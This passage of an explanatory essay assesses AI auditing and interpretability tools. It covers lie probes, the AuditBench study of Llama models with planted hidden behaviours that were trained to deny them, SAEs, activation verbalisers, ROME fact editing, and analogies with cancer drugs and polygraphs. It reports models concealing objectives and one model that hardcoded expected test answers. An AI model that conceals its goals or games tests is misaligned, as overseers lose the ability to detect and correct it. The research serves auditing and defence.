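In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the collection to measure how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals. They trained probes on instructed lies by four models. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. Adding the activations of a single layer raised this to 0.98. With that layer and only 100 transcripts, the probes reached 0.92.

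They then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. With all the training data and every layer, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the probe used activations, more training data usually made the transfer slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe learns details specific to the instructed lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction itself. Hopkins and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Gemma models to report their own lies. The AUROC was 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data and 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

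A low score on a new kind of lie is ambiguous, though, because the labels may be at fault. In the setting where the user has harmful plans, the probe for Llama scored 0.49. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answer key for Llama's responses there, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. Suppose every disagreement meant a wrong label. A perfect yes-or-no detector would then still have an AUROC of

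$$\frac{0.66 + 0.87}{2} = 0.765,$$

so errors in the key can't explain a score of 0.49. But if Llama reads the prompt as Gemma seemed to, as a request for a letter and not as a chance to mislead, then there are hardly any lies in this setting, and 0.5 is about what a good lie detector should get.

On Llama, the probe did best in the setting where models misdescribe themselves, but it still lost 0.18 there. Smith and colleagues based their experiment with Gemini and Qwen on this setting, so some of the "lies" in this setting may be sincere. The setting's prompts can also instruct the model to lie, as the training data did, and the probe may have detected that instruction.

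A detector that ignores belief can score well even when the labels are based on belief. In July 2026, EleutherAI, a research group, entered a lie-detection contest that labelled lies in the same way as Liars' Bench. Its main method had a small model answer the question itself and then check the suspect model's claims one by one. This reached an AUROC of 0.926, because most of the lies were also checkable factual errors. EleutherAI questions how far this counts as lie detection, since the method would not detect a belief that the model concealed throughout.

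### Scoring the auditor instead

An auditor usually wants to know whether something is wrong with a model, and researchers can know the answer in advance by planting a fault themselves. They then have one group of auditors search for the fault with the tool and another search without it, and count how often each group succeeds. This lets them score the tool without deciding what the model believes.

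Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early version from 2025. Four teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained it to pursue. Only the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed to find out. But four teams are too few to show what any single tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

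Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise reserved for Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and training against confession, 56 in total.

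The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has an extra tool. At the end it names ten possible behaviours, and it succeeds if another model judges that one of them is right. Ten guesses leave some room for luck, but the comparison is fair because the agent without a tool also gets ten. Each set-up had 16 attempts at each model, for a total of 896 attempts per set-up.

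| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. User sampling has it write the user's messages, and prefilling forces the first words of its reply. None of these methods requires access to activations. They helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent. User sampling, for example, exposed the model that praises Anthropic researchers, because that model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

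Honesty steering adds a direction to the activations that is supposed to make the model more honest. It hurt auditing, although that description would lead a reader to expect it to help. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, though they seemed to help a lot in one case. With an SAE, the agent found a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without a tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from hundreds of combinations of tool, behaviour and training, and the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with each of three other tools.

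An auditor who wants to find planted behaviours with an agent like this one can rely on these figures to judge the usefulness of SAEs, whether or not the dictionary items are the model's own concepts. For the same reason, the poor result is not evidence against that interpretation. The score depends on the agent as well as the tool, and the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE turned up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a better agent might narrow it.

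AuditBench didn't include a lie probe, but the same trial could test one. The agent would see the probe's score for each of the model's denials, and the researchers would count how many more behaviours the agent found with the scores than without them. That count would provide the evidence needed for the weak hope.

### What finding a planted behaviour supports

If a tool raises the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, we have good reason to use it in similar audits. That improvement doesn't justify trusting an audit that finds nothing, because the agent with the best tool still missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a problem in a sound model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

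The result also doesn't show that the models believe anything about themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the models display their behaviours, not that they know about them, and a model can flatter people without knowing it. There is some evidence that the models are aware of their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confession, the models confessed in about 9% of tests if they had learned their behaviours from conversations and 51% if they had learned them from documents. But Cooney and colleagues found that the original Llama, asked directly about four of these behaviours, confessed to them about a fifth of the time, although nobody had trained it to have them. The two sets of questions differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a confession from this model is still weak evidence that it knows anything about itself.

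It is harder to say how far the results carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. These models were trained on thousands of pages describing their own behaviour, and may well reproduce those pages when they continue raw text. If a flaw arose by itself, the training data would contain no such pages to reproduce.

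The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confession. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and the best was ahead by only 2.1 percentage points. That lead could easily be chance, since each success rate comes from 224 attempts and has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best resembles the way a future model might go wrong, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in as many ways as possible. If a tool helps only with models trained on documents, the evidence so far shows only that it can help find flaws that someone has already described in writing.

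## Comparing the tool with simpler ones that make no such claim

A tool that is better than nothing may still not be worth using. In AuditBench, an SAE helped the agent find a model's hostility to AI regulation, but three other tools helped much more. To learn what a tool adds, we need to compare it with the best simple method on a task, such as flagging harmful requests, that we can describe without mentioning the interpretation.

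If the tool outperforms the simpler method, it adds something, though perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. If the two perform equally well, the tool's accuracy is real but gives no reason to prefer it. If the tool does worse, people who found it useful for this task had probably compared it with something weak, or with nothing. That result would not refute the interpretation, because a tool that did find a model's own concepts could still do worse than a classifier trained directly for the task.

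Researchers can easily favour the new tool by accident. Suppose ten probes are equally good, and luck in the test data shifts each one's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.015 too high on average. A researcher who tries ten versions of a new tool and one version of the old one, and reports the best test score for each, will therefore tend to find an advantage that doesn't exist. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version on separate validation data and putting as much effort into the baseline as into the tool.

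### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind for SAEs. The task was to tell whether a user was asking for something harmful. To make it harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests and put harmful-looking text inside innocent ones, such as a request to count the text's words. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests the probes had not seen.

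The researchers expected probes that use SAEs to do better than ordinary linear probes on the unseen data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. If the dictionary items are the model's concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should pick out the ones related to harm rather than those patterns.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unseen ones. Probes that used a single SAE item couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 items did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unseen ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

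The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unseen ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the unseen prompts. On those, the reconstruction probe ranked about one in twenty pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt the wrong way round, while the ordinary probe got at most about one in a thousand wrong.

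A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the labels record a human idea of harmful intent, and the model's concept may be slightly different. An SAE could capture the model's concept exactly and still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would test the interpretation better, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect what humans consider harmful, and the ordinary probe does that better. The DeepMind team also said that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might perform worse than the probe. The team made SAE research a lower priority after these and other results.

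### A search over 113 tasks

One task might happen to suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. Their baselines were five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

They simulated a user who picks whichever method does best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes added. The change in test score measures what SAE probes add to the ordinary methods. This test is fair to a specialised tool, because a method that does worse on average can still be worth having if it does better on some tasks and the user can identify them.

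With plenty of data, the user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which a small set of meaningful items ought to help most:

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAEs |
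| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered prompts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

The description of an SAE item can mislead. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one item described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The item responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so its description was too broad.

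Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. The Anthropic probes used the highest value each item reached anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they switched to the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still read only the last token. Once they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had depended on the baseline not reading the whole prompt.

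### Finding faults and proposing concepts

SAEs did better at revealing problems in the data. Early in the DeepMind project, one of the best items for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. This presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so its near-perfect score is partly due to work done with an SAE.

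Simpler tools can often find the same faults. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE item that separated the two classes fairly well but mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. The two tools did about equally well here, but SAEs have practical advantages. Descriptions of many SAE items are already available online, and an SAE can separate several faults that a single probe would mix together.

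They found a similar near-tie in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of its labels were wrong, and both an SAE item and logistic regression flagged some of the errors. The SAE item was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. But when scored against the corrected labels, the two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the item must have been less accurate on the other sentences.

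Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are poor at acting on a concept somebody has already chosen but good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought of. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines can train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines to get thousands of candidate features. The researcher keeps those that predict clicks and has a language model describe them, which gives hypotheses such as "headlines about protests attract more readers". In earlier work that Peng and colleagues describe, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly.

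This is a win for SAEs, and it hardly depends on the claim about a model's own concepts. The researcher can check each hypothesis by finding headlines that mention protests and counting the clicks. An item that responds to only some of those headlines can still suggest the right idea, whereas the same unreliability would directly harm a detector. But the check can't reveal concepts the SAE didn't suggest, so this approach is much better for finding some explanations than for showing there are no others.

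In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks described a use for SAEs that tests of probing leave out. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because the two go together in the training data. The developer could retrain it on examples in which they don't go together. A developer who has no such examples can instead read the descriptions of the SAE items the classifier uses and switch off the ones about gender. Marks and colleagues had demonstrated this with a method called SHIFT, but Marks acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words also works well on the task they used. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often, since developers could put the effort into collecting the missing examples instead.

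SHIFT relies on the interpretation more than the headline study does, because a developer without labels can't check whether the classifier still uses gender. But it is enough for the items described as being about gender to carry most of the information about gender and little else; the dictionary doesn't have to be a complete list of the model's concepts. Researchers can test this on labeled data by hiding the labels from the person who switches off the items.

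### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

People also use SAEs for steering, which means adding an item's direction to the activations so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether items with clearer meanings steer better, using 90 SAEs for three models. They scored interpretability as Korznikov and colleagues did, by how well an item's description predicts what activates it. To score steering, they had a language model judge whether the output included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

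They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if interpretability and steering were unrelated. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide to steering, though it has some use. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau = 0.54$) and disappeared among those with the most active items.

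Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected items by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next word. This criterion does not depend on what an item means, yet it raised the average steering score on the smallest model from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a possible 2. They tried several subsets and kept the best for each SAE, which may have inflated the result.

They report that after this selection the correlation with interpretability vanished ($\tau$ = −0.069). But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage *improvement* in steering, not the final steering score. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.36. The less interpretable SAE improves more, by 100% against 80%, but it steers worse both before and after. So this correlation doesn't show that interpretable SAEs lose their advantage once people choose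 the right items.

SAE steering also has a much simpler alternative, which is to ask the model to include the concept. Peng and colleagues point to a benchmark in which asking worked better than steering with an SAE.

### Describing activations in words

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that describes the activations of another model, the *target*, or answers questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could use it to look for information that the target encodes but leaves out of its output. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers provide information about the target that isn't available from its input text.

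They began with a standard set of tasks. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks for two verbalisation methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model, and LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

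| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Activations of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | Activations of all tokens at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the target's input text from its activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its average accuracy over the six tasks was also 0.64. So a verbaliser could do well by reconstructing the target's input and then answering the question itself.

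To find out whose knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so someone could guess a person's country from the name alone. LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people and trained a new target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. With invented countries, foods and sports, both verbalisers scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

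Another possible explanation for these zeros is that the facts aren't in the activations, so a verbaliser can't report them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) notes that such facts may not be robustly present there. In that paper's version of the experiment, the targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

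The reverse experiment is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented facts. If the verbaliser reported only information from the target, it should never have answered correctly. LIT answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may have been guesses from a short list of possibilities, but even the guesses used facts and words that only the verbaliser had learned.

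Verbalisers are the clearest example here of a tool whose usefulness depended on the claim being true. A probe for harmful requests can still block them even if it turns out to track something unexpected. But a verbaliser's only output is a statement about what the target represents. If that statement comes from the verbaliser's own knowledge, the auditor has learned nothing about the target and could have got the same answer by showing the text to a chatbot. High accuracy on questions about currencies was a reason to trust a verbaliser's statements about hidden knowledge only if it got its answers from the target's knowledge.

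### Newer verbalisers

Some newer verbalisers have produced results that the text alone can't explain. Karvonen and colleagues trained *activation oracles* on about a million examples of varied tasks, using activations from ordinary models, then tested them on copies of those models that had learned something new. On shuffled facts about invented people, the oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% without the training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The facts were in neither the text nor the oracles' training data. Some of the improvement may still come from better guessing. One could measure this by giving the oracles activations from the original models, which had never learned the facts.

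In another test, the target gave hints about a secret word that it had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that read activations. But methods that only talk to the target beat the oracle on one of three secret-keeping tasks.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) judged activation oracles less favorably in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. When the target was working on a problem about how fast ice cubes melt, the oracle answered that the target was thinking about eggs laid by hens. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many apparent successes to the oracle reconstructing nearby text or using its own knowledge.

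Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied that some of the poor scores came from a badly placed threshold. The oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on one sycophancy test was 0.50. The AUROC was 0.83, because the oracle still gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. They also found a task on which an oracle beat a text-only baseline. The task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when it was given the activations from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the same model scored when given the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

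Bauer and colleagues, however, found that oracles trained for specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, and they recommend oracles mainly for complex, open-ended questions. As with SAEs, the simpler tool tends to do better once someone can specify the question and label examples. Even for open-ended questions, an oracle may not name a concept that is present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, so an auditor can't rule out a concept just because the oracle doesn't mention it.

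In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after both models were trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate, it captured 60% to 80% of the variance. As with SAEs, accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. The descriptions sometimes included false details, such as a king who wasn't in the input text.

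The descriptions can still provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts were in English but the responses were still in another language. Those faulty examples exist whether or not the descriptions accurately reported what the model represented. In a separate trial, AI agents with these descriptions were better than agents with baseline tools at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

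The descriptions' claims about a model's unspoken beliefs are harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But a verbaliser that recovered the text and judged whether it looked like a test would show the same pattern. A useful baseline would be an ordinary language model that reads the same transcripts and rates how artificial they look. The descriptions would add something if they predicted the target model's behaviour better than those ratings did.

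## Tools that work by another route than the one claimed

A cancer drug can kill tumour cells without acting on the protein its developers intended it to target. The route by which it does work determines which patients it will help and what side effects to expect. Refuting the claimed route and finding the real one usually take separate experiments, so people may use a tool for years knowing only that the original explanation is wrong.

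### Cancer drugs that don't need their target

Developers of a *targeted* cancer drug pick a protein that cancer cells seem to need and look for a molecule that blocks it. The interpretation is that the drug kills cancer cells by blocking that protein. Doctors may rely on this interpretation when they give the drug only to patients whose tumours contain a lot of the protein, and biologists rely on it when they use the drug in the laboratory to switch off the protein and see what happens.

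Researchers can test the interpretation by using CRISPR-Cas9 to cut the gene for the drug's target protein, so that cells can no longer make it. If cancer cells need the protein, they should then stop growing. If the drug works only by blocking the protein, it should have no further effect on cells that lack it. The second prediction is the stronger test. Cells might survive without the protein because they have adapted to its absence, or because a blocked protein does damage that a missing one doesn't. Neither possibility would explain why the drug kills cells that lack the protein.

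In 2017, *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reported this experiment for a protein called MELK. All 13 cancer cell lines tested could grow without it. A MELK inhibitor then in clinical trials did stop cells from dividing, but by acting on something else.

Earlier studies had used RNA interference to conclude that cancer cells need MELK. This method lowers the amount of a protein by destroying the RNA copies of its gene, but it often affects other proteins by accident. The 2017 paper describes a search for genes whose loss lets cells skip a checkpoint in cell division. All of the top 34 candidate RNA molecules had also lowered the level of the same protein, Mad2, so this one unintended effect could explain all 34 results. Cells also contain much more MELK when they are dividing, so anything that stops division will probably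 lower MELK too. A researcher who sees both happen can easily and wrongly conclude that the loss of MELK stopped the division.

A broader 2019 study by Lin and colleagues in *Science Translational Medicine* covered several drugs and targets in clinical trials. They found that drugs still killed cancer cells after the researchers deleted the proteins the drugs were supposed to act on. A review, *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, gives a new drug entering clinical trials only a 3% chance of approval in the United States, and cites poor checking of targets as a significant reason.

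For one of the drugs, OTS964, Lin and colleagues also found the real target. Its developers had thought it blocked a protein called PBK, but it kills cells by blocking another one, CDK11. Researchers did not know why blocking CDK11 kills cells until several years later, when a study described in *Therapeutic potential of CDK11 in cancer* (Blazek, 2023) explained it. Before a cell can make a protein from a gene, it has to cut unneeded stretches out of the gene's RNA copy, and OTS964 prevents the cell from activating the machinery that does this.

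The finding that OTS964 kills cancer cells still holds, because it never depended on PBK being the drug's target. Researchers now use the drug as a CDK11 inhibitor. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney*, a 2026 study of a rare kidney cancer, found that it halved the growth of two cell lines at 33.1 and 19.3 nanomolar. Ten mice with tumours survived for a median of 46.5 days when given the drug, compared with 37.0 days for ten that weren't. The researchers kept the dose low because higher doses had severely suppressed the bone marrow in earlier studies. That side effect makes sense if the drug interferes with RNA processing, which healthy cells also need.

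Once PBK is ruled out as the target of OTS964, there is no reason to choose patients by their PBK level. Suppose the drug would help 30 of every 100 patients with some cancer, whatever their PBK level, and a trial admits only the 20 with the most PBK. About six of them will respond, which is the same 30% rate as without selection, and the trial will have turned away about 24 patients whom the drug could have helped. The organisers can't detect the mistake from the trial's results, because it includes no patients with low PBK for comparison. They might even take the 30% as confirmation that the drug works in tumours with high PBK.

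Results from experiments that used the drug to switch off PBK are also in doubt. If cells stop dividing after a biologist adds OTS964, that is evidence about CDK11, not PBK. To test PBK's role, the biologist would have to repeat the experiment by deleting the PBK gene.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Retraining a language model could correct a false or outdated fact, but changing a few of its weights would take less computation. It seems sensible to find where the model stores the fact first and then edit the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues followed this plan in 2022, using *causal tracing* to locate facts and *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing) to change them.

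Causal tracing begins with a sentence the model can complete, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, the researcher runs the noisy version again but pastes in the original activations at one place in the network. If the right answer comes back, those activations must have carried information about it. As a fraction of what the noise destroyed, the tracing effect is

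$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If pasting in one layer's activations raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, that layer's effect would be $0.461/0.922 = 0.5$. Researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer usually has too little effect.

Averaged over many facts, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in fairly early *MLP layers*, the parts of the network that process each token separately. They therefore chose to edit there. ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a memory that turns a *key* into a *value*. The key $k_*$ is the layer's representation of the subject, here the Space Needle. The method first searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, say "Paris", and then changes the matrix so that the key produces this value:

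$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{u^\top}{u^\top k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $u^\top k$. The matrix $C$ summarises how keys vary over a large body of text, and including it helps keep that shift small for other subjects.

This algebra works for any layer that can influence the final prediction enough, whether or not that layer stored the old answer. The claim about storage is used only to choose the layer, and Hase and colleagues tested that choice.

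They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They measured success by the *rewrite score*, the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

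It wasn't. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how well each factor predicted the rewrite score:

| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
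| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less dramatic than they look. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. If nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% also doesn't mean that the choice among the remaining layers matters much.

Hase and colleagues' further experiments are more convincing because the outcomes varied more. They tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy input.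 Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

It is still unclear why ROME works at layers that don't seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered over several others. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They also give a reason for doubt. Swapping the layers of such a model around badly damages it, so one would expect it to matter where the new information enters.

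ROME remains useful for changing a model's answer to a question. Its users can test this directly by asking the question in different words and checking that answers about similar subjects stay the same. They can also choose which layer to edit by trying several on a sample of facts, without any theory of how the model stores facts. But they can't expect tracing a particular fact to show where to edit it.

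If edits succeed about equally often at layers that store a fact and layers that don't, a successful edit is almost no evidence of where the fact was stored. Many studies had relied on this kind of evidence, arguing that a component holds a concept because editing that component changed the model's behaviour.

Deleting information is a harder case. Suppose a company has promised to remove someone's home address from its model. A high rewrite score shows that the model now answers the test questions differently. But if the edit merely overrides the address, other layers may still contain it, and an unusual question might get the model to reveal it. The company would need separate evidence that the address is gone. A company that only wants its chatbot to give a new office address may not care whether the old one remains.

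Tracing may have led Meng and colleagues to good settings for ROME, even though it can't guide individual edits. ROME works better on average when it edits the representation of the subject's last token, where tracing also found large effects, and they chose layer 6 based on averaged tracing results. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while processing a sentence, not where to edit it.

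### Confessions to a polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The claim is that lying changes these responses in a way the examiner can recognise. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, focusing on polygraph screening of government employees for security risks.

The theory behind the polygraph is weak. Fear of being judged a liar affects the responses it records, but so does anxiety about taking the test. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others believe them guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. It also says that polygraph researchers have not developed and tested theories of what produces these responses, which makes it very hard to generalise from one setting to another.

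The polygraph still does better than guessing. The Council estimated its accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that among people like those in the studies, who had no training in beating the test, polygraphs could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Accuracy would probably be lower in real investigations. It would be lower still in screening, because a question about whether someone has *ever* revealed secrets is much vaguer than one about a particular theft, and an honest employee may not know the right answer.

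To show what screening would involve, the Council imagined 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an accuracy index (an AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the research gives any reason to expect. The same test then gives these results at two thresholds:

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive threshold:** fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| **Sensitive threshold:** pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
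| **Strict threshold:** fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| **Strict threshold:** pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the sensitive threshold, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the strict threshold, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. The Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

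However, the Council also thought that polygraph screening probably has some *utility*, by which it meant benefits other than detecting lies. Employees may confess to violations when they face the machine, or avoid committing them because they expect a test. People with something to hide may not apply for the job. The Council attributed these benefits to people's beliefs about the test rather than to its accuracy. An agency could check this by giving some employees a dummy machine that records nothing. If the dummy produced as many confessions as the real machine, the measurements would not be helping to produce them.

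Confessions can also make the machine look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test and 60 fail. The examiner presses only those who failed, and 20 of them confess. If researchers count only suspects who confess as guilty, they have 20 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and the test seems to catch 100% of liars instead of 60%. Confessions that suspects make because they believe in the machine can therefore be counted as evidence that it detects lies. The Council warns of biases like this in field studies, which often include cases where the examination itself affected the outcome.

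This benefit lasts only as long as the belief does. Suppose 50 employees have broken a rule and 40 of them think the machine works. If half of those 40 confess when tested and none of the other ten do, the agency gets 20 confessions. If a news report then convinces 30 of the 40 that the machine is unreliable, the agency will get only about five, although the machine has not changed. Publishing a refutation can therefore stop a polygraph from producing confessions, whereas refuting the claim about MELK did not make the drug any less deadly to cells.

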